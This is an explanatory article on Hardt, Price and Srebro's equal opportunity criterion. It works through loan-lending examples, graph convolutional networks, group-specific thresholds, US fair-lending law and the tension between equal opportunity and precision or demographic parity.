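# Equal opportunity as a fairness criterion and its measurement in graph neural networks

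## Classifiers, error rates and graph neural networks

Equal opportunity is a criterion for judging whether a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, treats groups of people fairly. It requires that deserving members of each group get the favourable prediction equally often. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for decisions such as lending, college admission and promotion. Researchers have since applied it to graph neural networks, which predict something about a person partly from data on the people linked to them. Most papers on fairness in these networks now report how far a model departs from equal opportunity.

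### Scores, thresholds and errors

A bank deciding on loan applications wants to know whether each applicant would repay. This outcome is the *label*, Y, with Y = 1 for repayment and Y = 0 for default. The bank has each applicant's *features*, such as income, debts and past repayments. A learning algorithm uses past loans with known outcomes to fit a function from features to a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability of repayment. The bank then picks a threshold. Applicants who score above it get the *prediction* Ŷ = 1 and the loan, and all others get Ŷ = 0 and are refused.

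The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If refusing a good borrower costs as much as lending to a bad one, a threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest errors, as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains, at least when the scores are the true probabilities. A bank that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan will set a higher threshold.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 700 of them would repay, and the bank uses a threshold of 0.5. Sorting the applicants by label and prediction gives a two-by-two table, often called a confusion matrix.

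| | Loan (Ŷ = 1) | Refusal (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 560 true positives | 140 false negatives | 700 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 90 false positives | 210 true negatives | 300 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

A real bank could not fill in the refusal column, because a lender observes default only among people who received a loan. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) notes this difficulty for credit data in general. The measures below also require labels for applicants who were refused.

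Most of the usual measures of a classifier are ratios of these four cells, abbreviated TP, FP, TN and FN. Here are the measures for the bank above, a stricter bank with a threshold of 0.8 (420 true positives, 30 false positives), and a bank that lends to everybody.

| Measure | Formula | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Lend to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
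| True-positive rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 86.2% | 93.3% | 70% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 77% | 69% | 70% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 83.0% | 73.0% | 82.4% |

The true-positive rate and precision are easy to mix up. The true-positive rate is the share of good borrowers who get a loan, which is 80% at the threshold of 0.5. It is calculated from the top row of the confusion matrix and matters most to applicants. Precision is the share of loans that go to good borrowers, which is 86.2% at the same threshold. It is calculated from the first column and matters most to the bank.

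Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, can be high even for a useless rule. In this example, lending to everybody is one percentage point more accurate than the strict bank's rule because most applicants repay. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, ignores true negatives, so it is nearly the same here for a working model as for lending to everybody.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures a classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.80, so a good borrower would outscore a bad one about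 four times in five. A model with a high AUC can still refuse most good borrowers if the bank sets the threshold too high.

All of this depends on which outcome is coded as 1. Equal opportunity assumes that 1 is the advantageous outcome, here repayment. Credit-risk models often predict default instead and code that bad outcome as "positive". *Classification* warns that this swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative, so readers need to know the coding before they can interpret a reported true-positive rate.

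### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

A *sensitive attribute*, written S, is the characteristic that defines the groups being compared, such as gender, race, age or region. An auditor who knows S can make a separate confusion matrix for each group and compare the rates.

Hardt and colleagues reject *fairness through unawareness*, the idea of making the bank's model fair by deleting S from its inputs, because other features can still predict S. They call these features redundant encodings. A name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out. In an example from *Classification*, a visit to pinterest.com correlates only slightly with being female, but a whole browsing history contains enough such correlations to identify gender fairly well. If S helped to predict the label, a model trained without it will tend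 to learn nearly the same function from the remaining features.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter of the course notes for Stanford's MSE 125, simulates 5,000 people in two groups of about equal size. Their outcome depends mainly on ability to repay, which has the same distribution in both groups, and slightly on group membership. A third variable, representing ZIP code in a segregated city, correlates with both. A model with all three inputs gives the two groups average predictions that differ by 0.105, which matches the true difference in outcomes. When ZIP code is the only input, the averages differ by 0.147.

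The second model lost the ability variable as well as the group variable, so the wider gap can't be attributed to deleting S alone. A rough calculation from the simulation's equations suggests that a model with both ability and ZIP code would have shown a gap of about 0.04. Deleting S alone would therefore have narrowed the gap in this case, but the proxy would have preserved part of it.

Results on real data are similarly mixed. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested deletion in four policy settings. Disparities shrank somewhat in education crowdfunding and student outcomes but did not disappear in either. Deletion had no effect in housing safety, and in a mental health programme for inmates, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average.

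Predictions can also be unequal without proxies. *Predictably unequal?* attributes the uneven gains from machine learning in the US mortgage market mostly to the flexibility of the new models, and much less to any inference of borrowers' race. A flexible model can fit finer patterns in people's finances, and those patterns may favour one group without being proxies for group membership, so removing proxies would not correct this kind of inequality.

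US credit law nevertheless requires unawareness, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars protected attributes as model inputs. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues observe in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* that lenders' algorithms typically leave out race and gender but can still favour some groups. Gillis, who simulated a lender using Boston mortgage records, argues that regulators should rely less on lists of permitted inputs and test how the algorithm affects borrowers. Federal policy is currently moving the other way. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes the consumer-finance regulator's decision to stop using statistical tests of outcomes under the Act. Two organisations sued over the rollback in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*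 (2026).

### Graphs and message passing

So far, each applicant has been considered separately, but a *graph* also includes the connections between people. It consists of *nodes*, here people, and *edges*, which are links between pairs of nodes, such as friendships or money transfers. Each node's features form one row of a matrix X. The *adjacency matrix* A records the edges. It has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere.

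A graph neural network uses both matrices. It represents each node as a list of numbers, at first just the node's features. Its basic operation, *message passing*, updates these representations. An introduction in the online journal Distill breaks it into three steps: for every node, the network gathers the neighbours' current representations, combines them, for instance by adding them up, and applies a learned function to the result to get the node's new representation. One such round is a layer. After two layers, a node's representation contains information from neighbours of neighbours, and each further layer extends this by one step.

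The best-known version is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

where $H^{(l)}$ holds the representations after $l$ layers, one row per node, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

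The rest of the formula sets the weight of each neighbour. $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an edge from every node to itself, so that a node's update includes its own features. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that counts each node's edges, including the self-edge. *Exploiting Contextual Information with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that dividing by these counts is necessary because multiplying by a raw adjacency matrix changes the scale of the features. In the GCN, node $j$ enters the update of its neighbour $i$ with weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two nodes' counts. The result is close to an average over the neighbourhood, in which a neighbour with many links counts for less.

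Three people are enough to show the arithmetic. Anna and Ben share an edge, and so do Ben and Carla, but Anna and Carla do not. With self-edges the counts are 2, 3 and 2, so the matrix of weights, in the order Anna, Ben, Carla, is

$$\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.41 & 0 \\ 0.41 & 0.33 & 0.41 \\ 0 & 0.41 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the only feature is whether a person has ever missed a payment. Anna has and the others have not, so the starting values are 1, 0 and 0. The trained weight is set to 1 for simplicity, so ReLU changes nothing. After one layer, the values are 0.50 for Anna, 0.41 for Ben and 0 for Carla. Ben has never missed a payment, but his representation is now close to Anna's. After a second layer, the values are 0.42, 0.34 and 0.17. Carla's representation now reflects part of Anna's history, although Carla has never missed a payment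 and is not linked to anyone who has.

Whether this is a benefit or an injustice depends on whether Anna's history is informative about Ben and Carla. A network with only self-edges avoids the issue, because its formula reduces to $\sigma(H^{(l)}W^{(l)})$. This is a layer of a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), an ordinary neural network that treats each person separately. The MLP is therefore a natural baseline for measuring what the edges contribute.

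A full model has hundreds or thousands of features, and its last layer turns each node's representation into class probabilities. Training needs labels for only some of the nodes. Kipf and Welling trained on Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific documents in seven classes, using labels for 20 documents per class, 140 in all. The computation also used the features and citation links of every other document. The test cases are thus part of the same graph as the training cases.

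### Nodes, links and homophily

Predicting whether Ben will repay is *node classification*, where the model's output for node $i$ is a function of that node's final representation. In *link prediction*, the output depends on the representations of two nodes, $i$ and $j$, and the model predicts whether an edge exists, or should exist, between them. A social network that suggests new contacts does link prediction. The confusion matrix applies to both tasks, but in link prediction it counts pairs of people, who may belong to different groups, so defining a "group" requires an extra decision.

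How much the edges reveal about a person depends on *homophily*, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, measure it with a simple ratio:

$$h = \frac{\text{number of edges between nodes with the same value of } S}{\text{number of edges}}$$

If Anna and Ben belong to one group and Carla to another, one of the two edges stays within a group and h = 0.5. When one group is much larger than the other, h can be high even if links form at random. In a population split 90 to 10, random links would give h = 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²), so a value of 0.85 is weak evidence that people prefer their own group.

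Replacing S with the label Y gives *label homophily*, as opposed to *group homophily*. A graph can have a lot of one and little of the other. Label homophily makes neighbours useful for prediction. If people who repay mostly link to others who repay, Ben's contacts help predict whether he will repay. Group homophily makes unawareness even less promising on a graph than in a table. The bank can remove S from the feature matrix, but if most of Ben's neighbours belong to his group, their features and the pattern of edges still indicate his group. Chen and colleagues call this a key challenge for the field, since the adjacency matrix and the features often both encode the sensitive attribute and the network depends on both.

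Checking the inputs and the overall error rates is therefore not enough to establish whether a graph model is fair. Suppose the 1,000 loan applicants from the earlier example form two groups. In the first, 400 people would repay and 344 of them (86%) get the loan. In the second, 300 would repay and 216 of them (72%) get it. Together they make up the 560 out of 700 in the first table, a true-positive rate of 80%. The overall rate would also be 80% if both groups had a rate of exactly 80%, so it doesn't show the difference between them. Equal opportunity requires that there be no such difference, meaning that people who merit a positive prediction get it equally often in every group.

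## What equal opportunity requires and how decision thresholds can meet it

In the loan example, 86% of the good borrowers in one group get a loan, compared with 72% in the other, so the bank misses equal opportunity by 14 percentage points. To compare this with stricter criteria, we also need to count the applicants who would default. Suppose each group has 500 applicants and the bank's 90 bad loans are split as follows.

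| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 300 |
| Would repay and get the loan | 344 (86%) | 216 (72%) |
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Would default and get the loan | 40 (40%) | 50 (25%) |

### The definitions

Hardt and colleagues start from a stronger criterion, *equalized odds*. A predictor satisfies it if, among people with the same label Y, the prediction Ŷ is independent of the sensitive attribute S. For a yes-or-no prediction this means that any two groups $s$ and $s'$ have

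$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s,\, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s',\, Y=y) \quad \text{for both } y=1 \text{ and } y=0.$$

With y = 1 the equation requires equal true-positive rates, and with y = 0 it requires equal false-positive rates. *Equal opportunity* keeps only the requirement for y = 1:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s,\, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s',\, Y=1).$$

The bank fails both criteria, since its false-positive rates also differ, by 15 points.

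Hardt and colleagues justify the weaker version by arguing that people who would pay back a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. The criterion doesn't restrict how the bank treats people who would default, and whether that is acceptable depends on the decision. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) developed nearly the same idea at the same time in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. They call a difference in a classifier's error rates between groups *disparate mistreatment*, and they leave the choice of error rate to the application. For jailing people before trial, they suggest equal false-positive rates, because locking up an innocent person is the worse mistake. For loans, they suggest equal false-negative rates, so that no group's deserving applicants are refused more often than another's. The false-negative rate is 100% minus the true-positive rate (14%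 and 28% for the two groups here), so their criterion for loans is equivalent to equal opportunity.

### Why condition on the label?

The older criterion of demographic parity ignores the label and requires only that each group receive loans at the same rate. Hardt and colleagues' first objection is that a perfect predictor can violate it. In the example, 80% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 would repay. A bank that predicted every outcome correctly would lend to exactly these people, so its lending rates would differ by 20 percentage points, violating demographic parity. Its true-positive rate would be 100% and its false-positive rate zero in both groups, so it would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds.

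Second, careless decisions can satisfy demographic parity. A bank could choose carefully in group 1 and at random in group 2, as long as it approved the same share of each. This could happen unintentionally, since a model trained on few people from group 2 may predict poorly which of them will repay. Equal opportunity reveals the problem, because random selection misses more people who would repay than careful selection of the same number.

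Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives decision makers an incentive to improve their predictions. When a score predicts badly for a small group, a bank may make the most money by refusing most of that group, including its good borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the bank has to approve those good borrowers as often as good borrowers elsewhere. If it can't tell them apart from the rest of their group, it will also approve many people who default. The defaults cost the bank money, which it can recover by collecting better data. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker. This seems sensible because the applicants could not have improved the model themselves, although some of the burden can still fall on other applicants, as the numbers below illustrate.

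### One threshold per group

A bank can satisfy the criterion without retraining its model. Hardt and colleagues keep the model's scores and change only the thresholds, which is a kind of *post-processing*. To choose the thresholds, the bank needs a sample of people whose score, label and group it knows.

1. It draws a separate ROC curve for each group, with the true-positive rate on the vertical axis.
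2. It picks a true-positive rate, say 80%, and draws a horizontal line at that height. The line crosses each group's curve at some point.
3. It reads off the threshold at each crossing and uses it for that group. Both groups now have a true-positive rate of 80%.
4. It works out the profit, repeats the exercise for other rates, and keeps the most profitable one.

In the example, each repaid loan earns the bank one unit and each default costs it one unit. With accurate scores and no fairness requirement, the bank's best threshold is therefore 0.5 for everybody, which gives a profit of 560 − 90 = 470 units.

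| Common true-positive rate | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 2 | Bad loans, group 1 | Bad loans, group 2 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 10 | 45 | 435 |
| 75% | 0.78 | 0.45 | 14 | 60 | 451 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 22 | 80 | 458 |
| 86% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 40 | 110 | 452 |

Every row satisfies equal opportunity, and a true-positive rate of 80% is the most profitable of the four. Profit rises up to about this rate and falls after it. Hardt and colleagues show that the cost within each group is a convex function of its true-positive rate, so profit has only one peak. The bank can therefore find the best rate with *ternary search*. It computes the profit at two rates, discards the part of the range beyond the less profitable one, and repeats until the range is tiny.

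The thresholds are *deterministic*, meaning that two people in the same group with the same score always get the same decision. Matching true positive rates exactly with such thresholds relies on the ROC curves being continuous. If a score takes only a few values, the horizontal line may pass between two available points, and the match will be approximate unless the bank randomizes some decisions.

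At the 80% rate, the bank gives up 12 units of profit, and 24 more good borrowers in group 2 get a loan. But 24 good borrowers in group 1 lose theirs, because that group's rate falls from 86% to 80%. The bank could have avoided this by choosing the 86% row and giving up another 6 units of profit. So the bank takes on only part of the burden of uncertainty here, and the definition doesn't stop a bank from passing some of it on to good borrowers in the other group.

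The false-positive rates have also changed, from 40% to 22% in group 1 and from 25% to 40% in group 2. Someone who would default is now more likely to get a loan in group 2 than in group 1. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this effect and accept it because it gives the lender a reason to predict better for group 2.

A bank that has only yes-or-no predictions can still use the method, but with worse results. To raise group 2 from 72% to 86%, it would have to approve a random half of the group's refused applicants. The group would then have 125 bad loans, compared with 110 when the bank can pick the applicants with the next-best scores.

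### Why equalized odds may need a coin

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, which puts them at the same point of the ROC diagram. Deterministic thresholds can achieve this only where the two groups' curves meet. In the example, the score predicts better for group 1, and its curve lies above group 2's everywhere except at the two ends, where the bank lends to nobody or to everybody.

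The solution is to make the decisions for group 1 worse. At a threshold of 0.40, group 2 has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 40%. The bank can match these rates in group 1 by approving everyone who scores above 0.85 and a random third of everyone else. The 0.85 threshold alone gives a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Approving a third of the remaining good borrowers raises the true-positive rate to 80%, and approving a third of the remaining defaulters raises the false-positive rate to 40%.

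In general, the bank picks two thresholds for a group. It approves everybody above the higher one, refuses everybody below the lower one, and approves those in between at random with a fixed probability. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same true and false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues chose the pair with the fewest people in between.

Under equalized odds, profit in the example falls to 440, compared with 458 under equal opportunity. Group 1 gets as many bad loans as it did originally (40) but 24 fewer good ones, and group 2 does exactly as well as under equal opportunity. No one clearly benefits, but the criterion can again be defended by the incentives it creates. A bank under equalized odds can do no better in any group than in the group it predicts worst, so it has a strong reason to improve its predictions for that group, even if the group is small.

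### Is it enough to adjust the thresholds?

Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained for fairness from the beginning can't do better than one corrected afterwards, provided the correction starts from an ideal score. The ideal score is the true probability of repayment given all of a person's features and their group. The bank needs only this score and the person's group to derive the best predictor that satisfies equal opportunity, even among predictors that use all the features. The same holds for equalized odds.

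A second theorem covers real scores, which only approximate the ideal one. At a given threshold, the share of a group's good borrowers who exceed it may differ between the real and ideal scores, as may the share of its defaulters. The largest of these differences across both groups and all thresholds, $d$, measures how far the real score is from the ideal. If no mistake causes a loss of more than one unit, the average loss per person from the corrected score exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$. If the shares never differ by more than one percentage point, for example, the extra loss is at most 0.028 units per person.

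The guarantee only compares the bank's predictor with the best fair predictor that has the same features. If those features contain little information about repayment, even the best fair predictor will be poor. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting the thresholds only after the bank has run out of ways to get better features and more data. They also assume that the bank knows each group's error rates exactly, but in practice it must estimate them from a sample.

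The procedure needs only aggregate statistics about scores, labels and groups, so it works for scores from any source, including a graph neural network. But it requires knowing each new applicant's group.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on US credit data. The sample contained 301,536 TransRisk scores, which the credit bureau TransUnion calculated in 2003 on a scale from 300 to 850. The sensitive attribute was race, with four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

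Lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for their best loan rates, and 82% of people with that score did not default. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" takes this 82% rate as the break-even point for a hypothetical lender, which means that a loan to someone who defaults costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. The paper then computes the most profitable thresholds under five policies.

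| Policy | How it sets the thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The break-even score of each group | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | As above, and the same share of defaulters qualifies | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The same share of each whole group qualifies | 69.8% |

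The race-blind policy cost the lender almost nothing, but it failed equal opportunity. Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage. The scores also predicted default best for white people, the majority, and less well for the three other groups. Hardt and colleagues stress that these groups' lower ROC curves reflect less accurate prediction and do not mean that their members default more.

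Equal opportunity costs 7.2% of the maximum profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity. Equalized odds costs 19.8%, because the lender may no longer benefit from its more accurate scores for white borrowers. Equalized odds also leads to more cautious lending, so good borrowers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

Every predictor that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, so the best equal-opportunity policy always earns at least as much as the best equalized-odds policy. The comparison with demographic parity depends on the data, so another population could give a different result.

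The exact percentages do not show what fairness would cost a real lender, because Hardt and colleagues deliberately used default on any account, a more common outcome that makes the difference between the criteria easier to see. Default on a particular new loan was far rarer, about 2% at the same cutoff. The broader label has the advantage of being available even for people a given lender would have refused, as long as they had an account somewhere. It therefore avoids the problem in the loan example, where the outcomes of refused applicants are unknown, but it doesn't measure repayment of the loan in question.

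### Identical statistics, different causes

Equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity are *oblivious* criteria, meaning that an auditor can check them using only the joint distribution of labels, groups and predictions (or scores). For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, that distribution is the eight cells of two confusion matrices. The auditor doesn't have to know which features the model used or how it combined them. This is convenient because companies often keep their models secret, but it also limits what the auditor can find out.

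Hardt and colleagues demonstrate the limit with two imaginary situations. In Scenario I, one feature, such as the language a person speaks at home, only reveals group membership. A second feature, such as a person's financial record, is related to the group only through the label. Because the groups repay at different rates, the most accurate score combines both features and marks people down for belonging to the group that repays less often. This would look like profiling to most people. A score that used only the financial record would be slightly less accurate but would satisfy equalized odds.

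Scenario II has one feature, for example income. Income differs between the groups, and the chance of repayment depends only on income. The most accurate score is therefore income itself. Using it does not seem directly discriminatory, but it fails equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds, the bank would have to require a higher income from one group than from the other.

The authors choose the numbers so that the two situations produce identical data. Both the label and the group take the values 1 and −1 here, and the groups are equally large. About 88% of the group with S = 1 repay, and 12% of the other. In Scenario I, the financial record equals the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the most accurate score is

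$$R^* = S + \text{financial record} = S + Y + \text{noise}.$$

Good borrowers therefore have scores centred on 2 if S = 1 and on 0 if S = −1. In Scenario II, income has exactly the distribution that $R^*$ has in each group, and the probability of repayment at income $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, the same as at a score of $x$ in Scenario I.

Suppose the bank lends to everyone with a score above 0, the point at which repayment becomes more likely than default. Then 97.7% of good borrowers with S = 1 get a loan, compared with 50% of those with S = −1. The equal opportunity gap is about 48 percentage points in both scenarios, although the bank profiles people in one and looks only at income in the other.

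The correction is also the same in both scenarios. If the bank subtracts S from the score, the true-positive rate becomes 84% in both groups. In Scenario I, this means ignoring group membership. In Scenario II, it means requiring an income above 1 for people with S = 1 and above −1 for the others, which the paper calls a form of "corrective discrimination".

No oblivious test can separate these cases, however much data the auditor has. Access to the features would not be enough either. By construction, income in Scenario II equals the sum of the two features in Scenario I, so a dataset with all three is compatible with both scenarios. To tell them apart, the auditor would need to know or assume which variables cause which.

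For this reason Hardt and colleagues offer the criterion as a way to find possible problems, which somebody who knows the domain must then investigate. They don't treat passing or failing it as proof that a model is fair or unfair. They also warn that the whole analysis depends on a reliable label. A gap of 48 points would be a good reason to start an investigation, but the investigator couldn't determine from the number alone whether the gap comes from the model or from the distribution of income.

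### What philosophers mean by equality of opportunity

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares the use of "equality of opportunity" for classifiers with the older debate in political philosophy. *Formal* equality of opportunity, also known as "careers open to talents", requires that employers and others judge applicants only on relevant qualifications. For an algorithm, Heidari and colleagues equate it with deleting the sensitive attribute. An employer who demands the same degree from men and women satisfies formal equality of opportunity even if prejudice kept many women from getting the degree. *Substantive* equality of opportunity also requires fair access to the qualifications.

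Hardt's criterion differs from the formal version of equal opportunity because Hardt and colleagues reject unawareness and may give people with the same score different decisions. It is also not fully substantive, because it takes the labels as given and does not account for how people became good or bad borrowers.

It is closest to one form of substantive equality, which Heidari and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls. According to Rawls, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. Economists write this with a *circumstance* $c$, for which a person is not responsible, and an *effort* $e$, which stands for everything that can justify unequal results. The distribution $F$ of what people receive must then be the same for any two circumstances at equal effort:

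$$F(\cdot \mid c, e) = F(\cdot \mid c', e).$$

If the circumstance is the sensitive attribute, the effort is the label, and what a person receives is the prediction minus the label (Ŷ − Y, what they got minus what they deserved), the equation becomes equalized odds. A good borrower can receive 0 (a loan) or −1 (an undeserved refusal), and a defaulter can receive 0 or +1 (an undeserved loan). Equal opportunity covers only the good borrowers, so it equalizes the risk of an undeserved loss and ignores undeserved gains. Heidari and colleagues therefore call it the weaker measure.

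The moral case for equal opportunity rests mostly on substituting the label for effort, which implies that everyone with the same label is equally deserving. A woman who defaults because her employer underpays women has the label 0, so equal opportunity offers her no protection. Heidari and colleagues object that labels can reflect past injustice, and they want users to examine this assumption before relying on the criterion.

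A *luck egalitarian* would go further and compare people by their rank within their own group. In the paper's example, the pool has two women and two men. The more educated woman has five years of education, and the more educated man has seven. The luck egalitarian gives these two the same prospects. On the Rawlsian view, the woman should have the same prospects as the other man, who also has five years.

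An old objection to equality is that it can mean making everybody worse off. In the first row of the threshold table, the bank satisfies equal opportunity with a common rate of 70%, but good borrowers in both groups do worse than under the single threshold (86% and 72%). Heidari and colleagues mention a *max-min* rule as an alternative, which permits inequality only if it benefits the worst-off group. This rule would rule out the 70% row but allow a policy that left group 1 at 86% and raised group 2 as far as possible, even if a gap remained.

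### Are group thresholds legal?

A threshold that depends on race or sex requires using the sensitive attribute when making a decision. Zafar and colleagues noted that laws against disparate treatment, meaning different treatment of otherwise similar people, may prohibit this. They illustrate the conflict with an invented example in which police decide which of six pedestrians to stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. One classifier makes errors at equal rates for men and women, but it stops a woman and not a man with the same features. Another treats people with the same features identically, but it misses half the armed women and none of the armed men.

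In the United States, it is fairly clear that a lender may not set different thresholds by race or sex in its ordinary credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (govinfo, *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*) prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B (*§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*), a creditor may not "take a prohibited basis into account in any system of evaluating" creditworthiness, except where the law provides otherwise. The regulation also bans considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of the transaction, and it has no exemption for lenders who want to equalize error rates.

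Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, provided that applicants aged 62 or over do at least as well as younger ones. A lender could therefore lower the threshold for older applicants but not raise it, even if good borrowers over 62 were already getting loans more often than younger ones and equal opportunity therefore required a higher threshold.

The other important exception is the special purpose credit program, which lets a lender serve people who would not otherwise get credit. It is the nearest legal equivalent of a lower threshold for one group. The CFPB's *§ 1002.8 Special purpose credit programs* no longer allows a for-profit lender to use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. That restriction does not apply to non-profit lenders or to programs that federal or state law expressly authorizes.

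The 2026 rule that ended the CFPB's use of statistical tests of outcomes also restricts special purpose programs. It took effect on July 21, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations had sued in Washington in May, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The suit Rouzer reports, filed in Massachusetts in October, is a second challenge. Both suits concern the outcome tests, the special purpose programs and the rules against discouraging applicants. Neither challenges the ban on considering race and sex in credit decisions, so group thresholds would remain illegal even if the plaintiffs won on every claim.

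Lenders can still measure the gap. Regulation B allows them to use some otherwise forbidden information for a self-test, but not to evaluate applicants. A lender that finds a gap has to close it without looking at any applicant's group.

Zafar and colleagues add a constraint during training to equalize false-negative rates. Their method measures how far each good borrower whom the model refuses falls short of the decision boundary. It then limits the covariance between these shortfalls and the sensitive attribute, so that the shortfalls are not concentrated in one group. The finished model doesn't need the attribute as an input, and two applicants with the same features get the same decision. In their experiments, accuracy often fell only slightly. The covariance is only a proxy for the error rates, so the rates may not come out exactly equal. Leaving the attribute out of the model's inputs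 also may not settle the legal question, because training still uses it and Regulation B covers "any system" of evaluating creditworthiness.

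## Where equal opportunity agrees and conflicts with other group criteria

A lender that closes its equal opportunity gap may widen its gap on another fairness criterion. Whether it can satisfy two criteria at once depends mostly on whether the groups have the same base rate.

Groups 0 and 1 have 100 loan applicants each, of whom 50 in group 0 and 20 in group 1 would repay. The model accepts 40 of the 50 who would repay in group 0 and 16 of the 20 in group 1, so the true-positive rate is 80% in both. It also accepts 5 of the 50 who would default in group 0 and 8 of the 80 in group 1, so the false-positive rate is 10% in both. The model therefore satisfies equalized odds, which includes equal opportunity.

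Its *selection rate*, the share of a group that gets a loan, is 45% in group 0 and 24% in group 1, so it fails demographic parity. It also fails *predictive parity*, which requires equal precision, because 88.9% of the loans in group 0 go to people who repay, compared with 66.7% in group 1.

The table compares these decisions with three other ways of treating group 1. The decisions for group 0 stay the same throughout.

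| Decisions | Good borrowers accepted | Defaulters accepted | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Selection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 80% | 10% | 45% | 88.9% |
| Group 1, equalized odds | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 10% | 24% | 66.7% |
| Group 1, equal opportunity and predictive parity | 16 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 80% | 2.5% | 18% | 88.9% |
| Group 1, equal opportunity and demographic parity | 16 of 20 | 29 of 80 | 80% | 36.3% | 45% | 35.6% |
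| Group 1, demographic parity only | 20 of 20 | 25 of 80 | 100% | 31.3% | 45% | 44.4% |

### Precision depends on the base rate

Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$. The model accepts $n \cdot p \cdot \text{TPR}$ good borrowers and $n(1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$ defaulters, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both:

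$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The relationship is easier to see as odds, meaning the number of good loans for each bad one:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Under equalized odds, TPR/FPR is 80/10 = 8 in both groups. Multiplying this ratio by a group's base-rate odds gives the number of good loans approved for each bad one. The base-rate odds are 50/50 = 1 in group 0 and 20/80 = 1/4 in group 1, so the model approves eight good loans for each bad one in group 0 but only two in group 1. It approves the same share of good borrowers in both groups, but group 1 has a higher proportion of defaulters who could be approved by mistake.

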